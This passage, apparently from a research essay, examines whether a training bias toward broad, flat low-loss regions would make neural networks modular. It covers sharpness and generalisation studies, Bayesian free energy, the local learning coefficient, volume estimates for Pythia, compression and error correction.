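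One would train perhaps fifty fully connected networks with the penalty and fifty without it. Because the penalty changes the loss landscape, one would then have to remove it and continue training all the networks on the plain loss until they reached the same error. If the modular networks then lost their modules, it would mean that the modular solutions weren't stable without the penalty.

Before measuring the surviving networks, one would rescale every neuron until its incoming and outgoing weights were the same size, because unbalanced weights change the curvature without changing the function. The weights between modules would have to stay free to vary, even those close to zero. Different modularity scores can conflict, so the networks should be scored both by their weights and by how much intervening on one part changes another.

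The experiment would measure volume at several loss thresholds, because the balance between compensation and interference can change with the scale. If compensation between parts matters most, the undivided networks should have more volume at the thresholds that training reaches. If interference between free directions matters most, the modular networks' volume should shrink more slowly as the threshold falls and eventually be larger than that of the undivided networks. Estimating the LLC of each module and of the whole network would help explain the result.

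The four-function task has a separate output for each function, and Fischer's inequality implies that splitting a network reduces breadth the most in this arrangement. A fair test should therefore also include a task like the retina problem, where both modules contribute to a single answer. If modular networks were broader on both tasks at thresholds relevant to training, Wentworth's hypothesis would have its first solid support. If they were narrower on both, the argument from free directions could hold only at scales too fine to matter in practice.

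## Whether training prefers broad regions, and whether that would produce modules

Even if the proposed experiment supported Wentworth by showing that modular networks have more low-loss volume than undivided ones, the hypothesis would predict modules only if training favoured regions with more volume. Training by guessing would, because if one drew parameters at random until the loss fell below a threshold, the chance of stopping in any low-loss region would be proportional to its volume. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Chiang and colleagues tried this in 2022 and found that the resulting networks generalised about as well as those from gradient descent, at least on very simple tasks.

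Gradient descent avoids some sharp optima. At a distance d from the bottom of a parabola with curvature h, the slope is hd, so a step of size η changes the distance from d to (1 − ηh)d. If h is larger than 2/η, each step overshoots by more than the last, and the parameters can't settle. With a step size of 0.1, the limit is a curvature of 20. The toy network that outputs abx has a largest curvature of 4 at a = b = 1 and about 200 at a = 10, b = 0.1, so training with this step size can settle at the first point but not the second, even though both give the same function. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) describes this instability as perhaps the simplest way gradient descent screens out solutions, and cites evidence that larger steps and smaller batches lead to flatter minima.

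This is a real preference for flatness, but it depends only on the steepest direction, whereas volume depends on all of them. The difference matters for modules. The case against modularity used two parameters with curvatures of 1, either independent or with an interaction of 0.6. Which pair is flatter depends on the measure:

| Measure | Independent | Interacting | Flatter pair |
|---|---|---|---|
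| Largest curvature | 1 | 1.6 | Independent |
| Sum of curvatures | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| Relative low-loss area | 1 | 1.25 | Interacting |

The top row holds generally, because a Hessian's largest eigenvalue is never smaller than its largest diagonal entry. Interaction between otherwise independent parameters can therefore raise the largest curvature but can't lower it. Gradient descent's best understood preference, for a low largest curvature, thus tends to favour separate parts, while a preference for volume, as measured by the Hessian, tends to favour interacting ones.

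Training's preference for broad regions is probably slight. The stability limit excludes optima that are too sharp but doesn't rank the rest. In the linear network that copies two inputs, the modular and mixed solutions have identical eigenvalues, so the limit doesn't favour either. *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025) also describes a bias in training towards small parameter norms, which conflicts with the bias towards low sharpness.

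### Trading loss against breadth

Bayesian learning explains more exactly why breadth might matter. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every parameter setting and updates these probabilities as data arrive. If a setting has average loss L over n examples, where the loss on each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the setting gives it, then those examples multiply the setting's probability by e^(−nL).

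Within a region, settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum keep a similar probability, and the rest lose most of theirs. By the volume law for the local learning coefficient, λ, these settings have a volume of about c · n^(−λ). The region's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is now its minimum loss. The negative logarithm of this is the free energy:

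F ≈ nL + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. In an interview on AXRP, Murfet describes a competition between optima where the loss is locally a sum of ten squares and optima where it is a sum of eight, which have learning coefficients of 5 and 4. Suppose the ten-square solution has a loss of 0.50 and the simpler eight-square solution has a loss of 0.51.

| Examples | F, simpler solution | F, more accurate solution | Odds |
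|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.4 | 73.0 | 37 to 1 for the simpler |
| 650 | 357.4 | 357.4 | About even |
| 1,000 | 537.6 | 534.5 | 22 to 1 for the more accurate |

A Bayesian learner favors the simpler solution only until n reaches about 650, because the loss term grows in proportion to n and the breadth term only in proportion to log n. So if a modular solution is even slightly less accurate than a non-modular one, the learner will stop favoring it given enough data. If the losses are exactly equal, the preference for the solution with the lower coefficient keeps growing with n.

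Murfet expects a Bayesian learner to jump between qualitatively different solutions as data accumulate, and reports that language models with about three million parameters pass through four or five distinct stages of training, mostly without visible changes in the loss curve. But these models learned by gradient descent, and Murfet says there is no rigorous justification yet for extending the theory from Bayesian learning to gradient descent.

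### The rescaling objection

A standard objection to flatness is that it can change while the network's function stays the same. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) apply the rescaling of ReLU neurons described earlier to whole layers, multiplying one layer's weights by α and dividing the next layer's by α.

A network with two weights, w and v, outputs v · max(0, wx). If its task is to return x, and its inputs are positive with squares that average one, the loss is (wv − 1)², as in the toy network.

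| w | v | Largest curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | About 200 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | About 20,000 | 100 |

All three settings give the same output on every input, so they generalise equally well. Dinh and colleagues proved that one can make the largest curvature of any such minimum arbitrarily large, provided its Hessian isn't zero.

They also showed that volume fails as a measure, because every minimum of this kind has infinite volume. At a given w, the weight v can move by about √ε/w in either direction, so the area between w = 1 and w = W is about 2√ε · log W, which grows without limit as W increases. Volume therefore can't rank these minima unless one restricts the range of the parameters.

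The objection is stronger against flatness as an explanation of generalisation than against Wentworth's hypothesis. Training starts from parameters of a particular size and takes steps of a particular size, so it can treat two parameter settings differently even if they compute the same function. Rescaling also leaves the local learning coefficient unchanged, at ½ in every row of the table. The objection does rule out comparing the raw curvature of a modular network with that of an undivided one.

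### Flatness and generalisation

Most measurements of breadth in trained networks come from attempts to predict generalisation. Wentworth's hypothesis doesn't require flat networks to generalise well, but Bushnaq's informal argument from abstraction to generality to breadth depends on some connection between breadth and generalisation.

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained networks with every combination of three values for seven settings, such as depth, batch size and learning rate. This gave 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10, and more than 10,000 with repeats and a second dataset. They trained each network to about the same loss, then scored each of 40 measures by its rank correlation, from −1 to 1, with the gap between a network's training and test error.

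Sharpness measures did best overall. The most successful one, which scales its disturbances to the size of each weight, scored 0.484, meaning that it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly. The number of parameters scored −0.175. The best sharpness measure scored 0.762 when only the learning rate varied, but 0.148 when only the amount of dropout varied.

The result did not carry over to newer networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) used measures of sharpness that rescaling can't change, which removes Dinh and colleagues' objection. Among 56 image transformers with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, the correlation between sharpness and error was close to zero or negative. Among 72 image models fine-tuned with different settings, flatter ones did consistently worse on several unfamiliar types of image. Among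 50 language models that differed only in their random seed, errors on one set of unfamiliar sentences ranged from 45% to 95%, but their correlation with sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

Andriushchenko and colleagues found that sharpness mostly tracked the learning rate. Large learning rates often help when training a network from scratch, but they can damage useful features when fine-tuning a pretrained one. This would explain why flatness predicted generalization so well in Jiang and colleagues' study, where several of the settings they varied changed the amount of noise in training.

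The best measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues analysed a linear network that multiplies each input by a coefficient, where each coefficient is the product of two weights. With suitable rescaling, average sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. Coefficients of (1, 0, 0, 0) therefore have lower average sharpness than (½, ½, ½, ½) but higher worst-case sharpness. Average sharpness is the better guide when only a few inputs matter, and worst-case sharpness is better when they all do.

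Even a perfectly chosen measure of flatness might not be enough to predict generalisation. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found settings in which some of the flattest two-layer ReLU networks don't generalise. In one of these settings, algorithms that optimise for flatness still produced networks that generalised, so something other than flatness must have helped. Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, trained thousands of networks and found groups with almost the same curvature but different test accuracy. The more accurate group had low-loss paths between separately trained networks. Training on wrong labels could also produce networks that were in very flat regions but generalised badly.

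Newer work has revived flatness in narrower forms:

- Shoham and Mor-Yosef (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, replace the size of the Hessian with a "soft rank", roughly a count of its steep directions. They show that it captures the expected generalisation gap when a network's confidence matches its accuracy and some further conditions hold.
- *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports a strong correlation for another new measure of the Hessian.
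- *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) finds a clear trend in two convolutional architectures. In a third, the networks cluster by the optimizer that trained them.
- Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, combine sharpness with a measure of complexity in 16 different ways. Suitable pairs explain a lot in many settings, but some failures remain, and the results depend heavily on the size of the disturbance.

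*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) proposes interpreting sharpness relative to the complexity of the learned function, without assuming that flatter is better. That seems right, since a complicated task may need a sharper solution. The success of the soft rank fits Hebbar's view that the number of flat directions matters more than the sum of the curvatures. However, most of these studies measured the steepest direction or an average over directions, so they provide little evidence about volume, and none compared modular networks with non-modular ones.

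### Dropping the Hessian

*Why I stopped being into basin broadness* gives a different reason to lose interest in flatness. The Hessian combines derivatives of the loss with derivatives of the network's outputs. The loss derivatives only describe how far the outputs are from their targets, so any interesting information about the network is in the Jacobian, the matrix of output derivatives. The post recommends studying the Jacobian directly.

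The Jacobian contains the behavioural gradients from Hebbar's argument. The dot product of two of them measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. For the four-parameter network that outputs v · max(0, wx + c) + d, the gradients were (1, 1, 1, 1) at x = 1, (2, 1, 2, 1) at x = 2 and (0, 0, 0, 1) at x = −1. Training on x = 1 therefore affects the output at x = 2 six times as much as at x = −1. A table of these dot products, the neural tangent kernel, is a standard tool for modelling generalisation. It has the same nonzero eigenvalues as GGᵀ, but it also shows which inputs affect each other, which is lost in any single number for breadth.

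A commenter replied that singular learning theory answers the post's question. The commenter said the idea of broad basins is roughly right, but second derivatives are the wrong way to measure them. For example, the loss w₁⁴w₂⁶ has a zero Hessian at the origin, so curvature gives no information there, but its learning coefficient is 1/6. The commenter added that the theory's predictions for large n already hold at about n = 200.

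The reply is convincing about the Hessian, and it applies to the Jacobian too. At a = b = 0 in the toy network, every behavioural gradient is zero, although the learning coefficient is ½. The post mentions zero Jacobians as an exception. But the commenter conceded that real training isn't Bayesian and said only in general terms that Bayesian quantities are still highly relevant to it.

### How close gradient descent comes

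The most direct evidence on this comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting points. They stopped training each network when it classified all its training data correctly, recorded its answers on a test set, and counted how often each pattern of answers appeared. One can then compare these frequencies with the probabilities a Bayesian learner would assign to the same patterns. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* cites the study as evidence that gradient descent is approximately Bayesian.

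This method treats two networks as the same if they give the same outputs, whatever their internal structure. Even perfect agreement would therefore not show whether training prefers a modular implementation of a function to a tangled one.

There is also good reason to expect gradient training and Bayesian learning to disagree at small scales. Suppose the starting parameters have a spread of 1 in each of two directions, with curvatures of 1 and 0.01. After 500 gradient steps of size 0.01, the spread is about 0.007 in the steep direction and 0.95 in the shallow one, a ratio of about 145. After 1,000 steps the ratio is about 21,000. For a Bayesian learner with plenty of data, the ratio stays at 10. Adding equal noise in all directions would correct this, but the noise in ordinary training is stronger in steep directions.

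Scherlis and Belrose's *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* rejects the strong claim that training draws networks from the Bayesian distribution. It considers it more plausible that the chance of training ending in a given basin is proportional to the volume of that basin's low-loss neighbourhood, even if training doesn't sample evenly within the neighbourhood.

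Training isn't guaranteed to prefer broad regions. Gradient descent reaches a region from all the starting points that lead downhill to it, and even a narrow region can have many of these. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would almost exactly equal the probability that training produces it. This would be the most useful quantity to compare between modular and undivided solutions when testing Wentworth's hypothesis.

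Their own method measures the volume of the low-loss neighbourhood. It picks random directions, finds how far the parameters can move along each before the outputs change by a set amount, and calculates the volume from these distances. Simple random sampling nearly always misses the long, flat directions and gives an answer millions of orders of magnitude too small, so they use records kept by the optimizer to favour flatter directions. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that a random draw from the starting distribution has a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of matching the trained model's behaviour. They don't know how far this estimate is from the true value.

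They also trained an image classifier to do well on its training data but badly on a separate set of images. It had a smaller volume than a normal classifier, which fits the idea that solutions that generalize are broad. This doesn't show that volume guides training, because the researchers changed the loss to get the worse network.

### Volume or dimension

Scherlis and Belrose want to know the volume itself, while the learning coefficient λ measures only how fast the volume shrinks as ε decreases. Defenders of the coefficient argue that the constant c in V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ hardly matters with enough data. It adds a fixed −log c to the free energy, while the λ log n term grows with the number of training samples n.

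The amount of data needed for free directions to matter more than width depends on the number of parameters. With n = 10¹² data points, freeing one parameter lowers λ by ½ and multiplies the probability by a million. Making 145 other directions 10% wider has the same effect, because 1.1¹⁴⁵ is also about a million. In a network with a billion parameters, small differences in width could easily outweigh thousands of free directions. Real Hessians also tend to have eigenvalues spread over many orders of magnitude, so it is unclear which directions to count as free. The defenders are right that free directions matter more in the limit of infinite data, but actual networks may be far from that limit.

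In the earlier example with 100 interacting pairs, the modular network had more volume only at loss scales too small to matter in ordinary training. But a Bayesian learner would switch to the modular network after about five billion examples, which is modest by language model standards.

Measuring the volume at many values of ε would give both quantities. When Scherlis and Belrose did this for Pythia 31M, the volume shrank roughly as ε^(N/2), where N is the number of parameters, as it would if there were no free directions. They suspect that their choice of behavioural measure or starting distribution hides the degeneracy.

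This result may also come from the sampling. If the loss is x² and a second parameter y is free, almost every random direction includes some movement along x, so the distance to the boundary shrinks as √ε. Squaring that distance gives an estimated area proportional to ε, but the true area, with y limited to a fixed range, is proportional to √ε. Only the rare samples that point almost exactly along y would show the difference, so the result isn't strong evidence against free directions.

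### Breadth and compression

A broad optimum should be easy to compress, because its parameters don't need to be precise. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, turned this into a formula. They consider rounding each of a network's N parameters to a grid and require a grid cell to have no more volume than the low-loss region. This gives an approximate number of bits per parameter:

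b ≈ (λ/N) · log₂(1/ε)

With 100 parameters and a permitted loss increase of 1/1,024, each parameter needs 3 bits if the learning coefficient is 30 and 2 bits if it is 20. The argument is informal because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of a long, thin region.

Researchers tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, rounding the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the estimated learning coefficient had a close linear relationship with the precision at which the loss reached that threshold (R² = 0.98). The fits leave out some checkpoints, and the estimates are sensitive to their settings and probably differ from the true coefficients. Even so, this is good evidence that the estimates measure something real in large models.

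In the checkpoints they plot, the learning coefficient rises during training. Scherlis and Belrose likewise found that volume tends to fall. So training moves towards narrower regions, which the free-energy formula allows when the loss is falling fast enough. Any preference for broad regions has to show up between solutions with similar losses.

Compression also gives a reason to doubt that a preference for broad regions would produce modules. Csordás and colleagues' double-addition network learned two separate adders, but a network with a single shared adder might well have a shorter description. Perhaps directing both pairs of numbers to one adder would have taken more parameters than it saved, but if not, training did not find the simpler solution.

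### Breadth without modules

A network can also reach a broad region without dividing into modules. The simplest way is to leave capacity unused. In Araya and colleagues' example, 47 spare neurons gave 517 free directions.

Redundancy can also make an optimum broad. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, a, whose correct value is 1. The loss is (a − 1)², which has a curvature of 2. If the network averages three such weights instead, the loss is ((a₁ + a₂ + a₃)/3 − 1)², which has a curvature of ⅔ in one direction and zero in the other two. Using one weight and leaving two idle would also give two directions with zero curvature, but the curvature in the third would still be 2. The averaging network is therefore broader, because its copies can compensate for each other.

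*Simple versus Short* (Murfet, 2024) describes a subtler source of breadth, error correction. Murfet considers a computer that reads its program one symbol at a time and has a small probability x of misreading a particular symbol. If one misreading can spoil the output, the output's probabilities change in proportion to x, and the loss is proportional to x². If the computer runs the program three times and takes a majority vote, at least two runs have to go wrong to spoil the output. This has a probability of about 3x², so the loss is about 9x⁴. With five runs, the loss is about 100x⁶.

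| Runs | Loss, roughly | Learning coefficient | Largest x for a loss of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x² | ½ | 0.01 |
| 3 | 9x⁴ | ¼ | 0.06 |
| 5 | 100x⁶ | 1/6 | 0.11 |

Error correction makes the solution broader, although the program is no shorter and every symbol still matters. Other things being equal, a Bayesian learner would prefer the version with error correction.

This computer's misreadings are independent, so a vote can correct them. In a neural network, a changed weight stays changed every time the network uses it, so for a vote to work the network would need separate copies of the mechanism, each with its own weights. Murfet says nobody knows whether training favours error correction, and suggests looking at "backup heads", attention heads that take over when others fail.

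Error correction might sometimes produce modules. If a system runs several copies of a computation separately and combines their outputs by majority vote, the copies exchange very little information, so they have small interfaces. But the copies would all do the same job, so finding them wouldn't help a researcher locate a network's goals in one part and its model of the world in another. Error correction can also make a system less modular, because some codes spread each piece of information over many components.

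A preference for breadth would produce the modules Wentworth had in mind only if dividing the work were an easier way to gain breadth than leaving neurons idle, copying mechanisms or spreading information around. Nobody has measured how much breadth each of these four adds in the same network.
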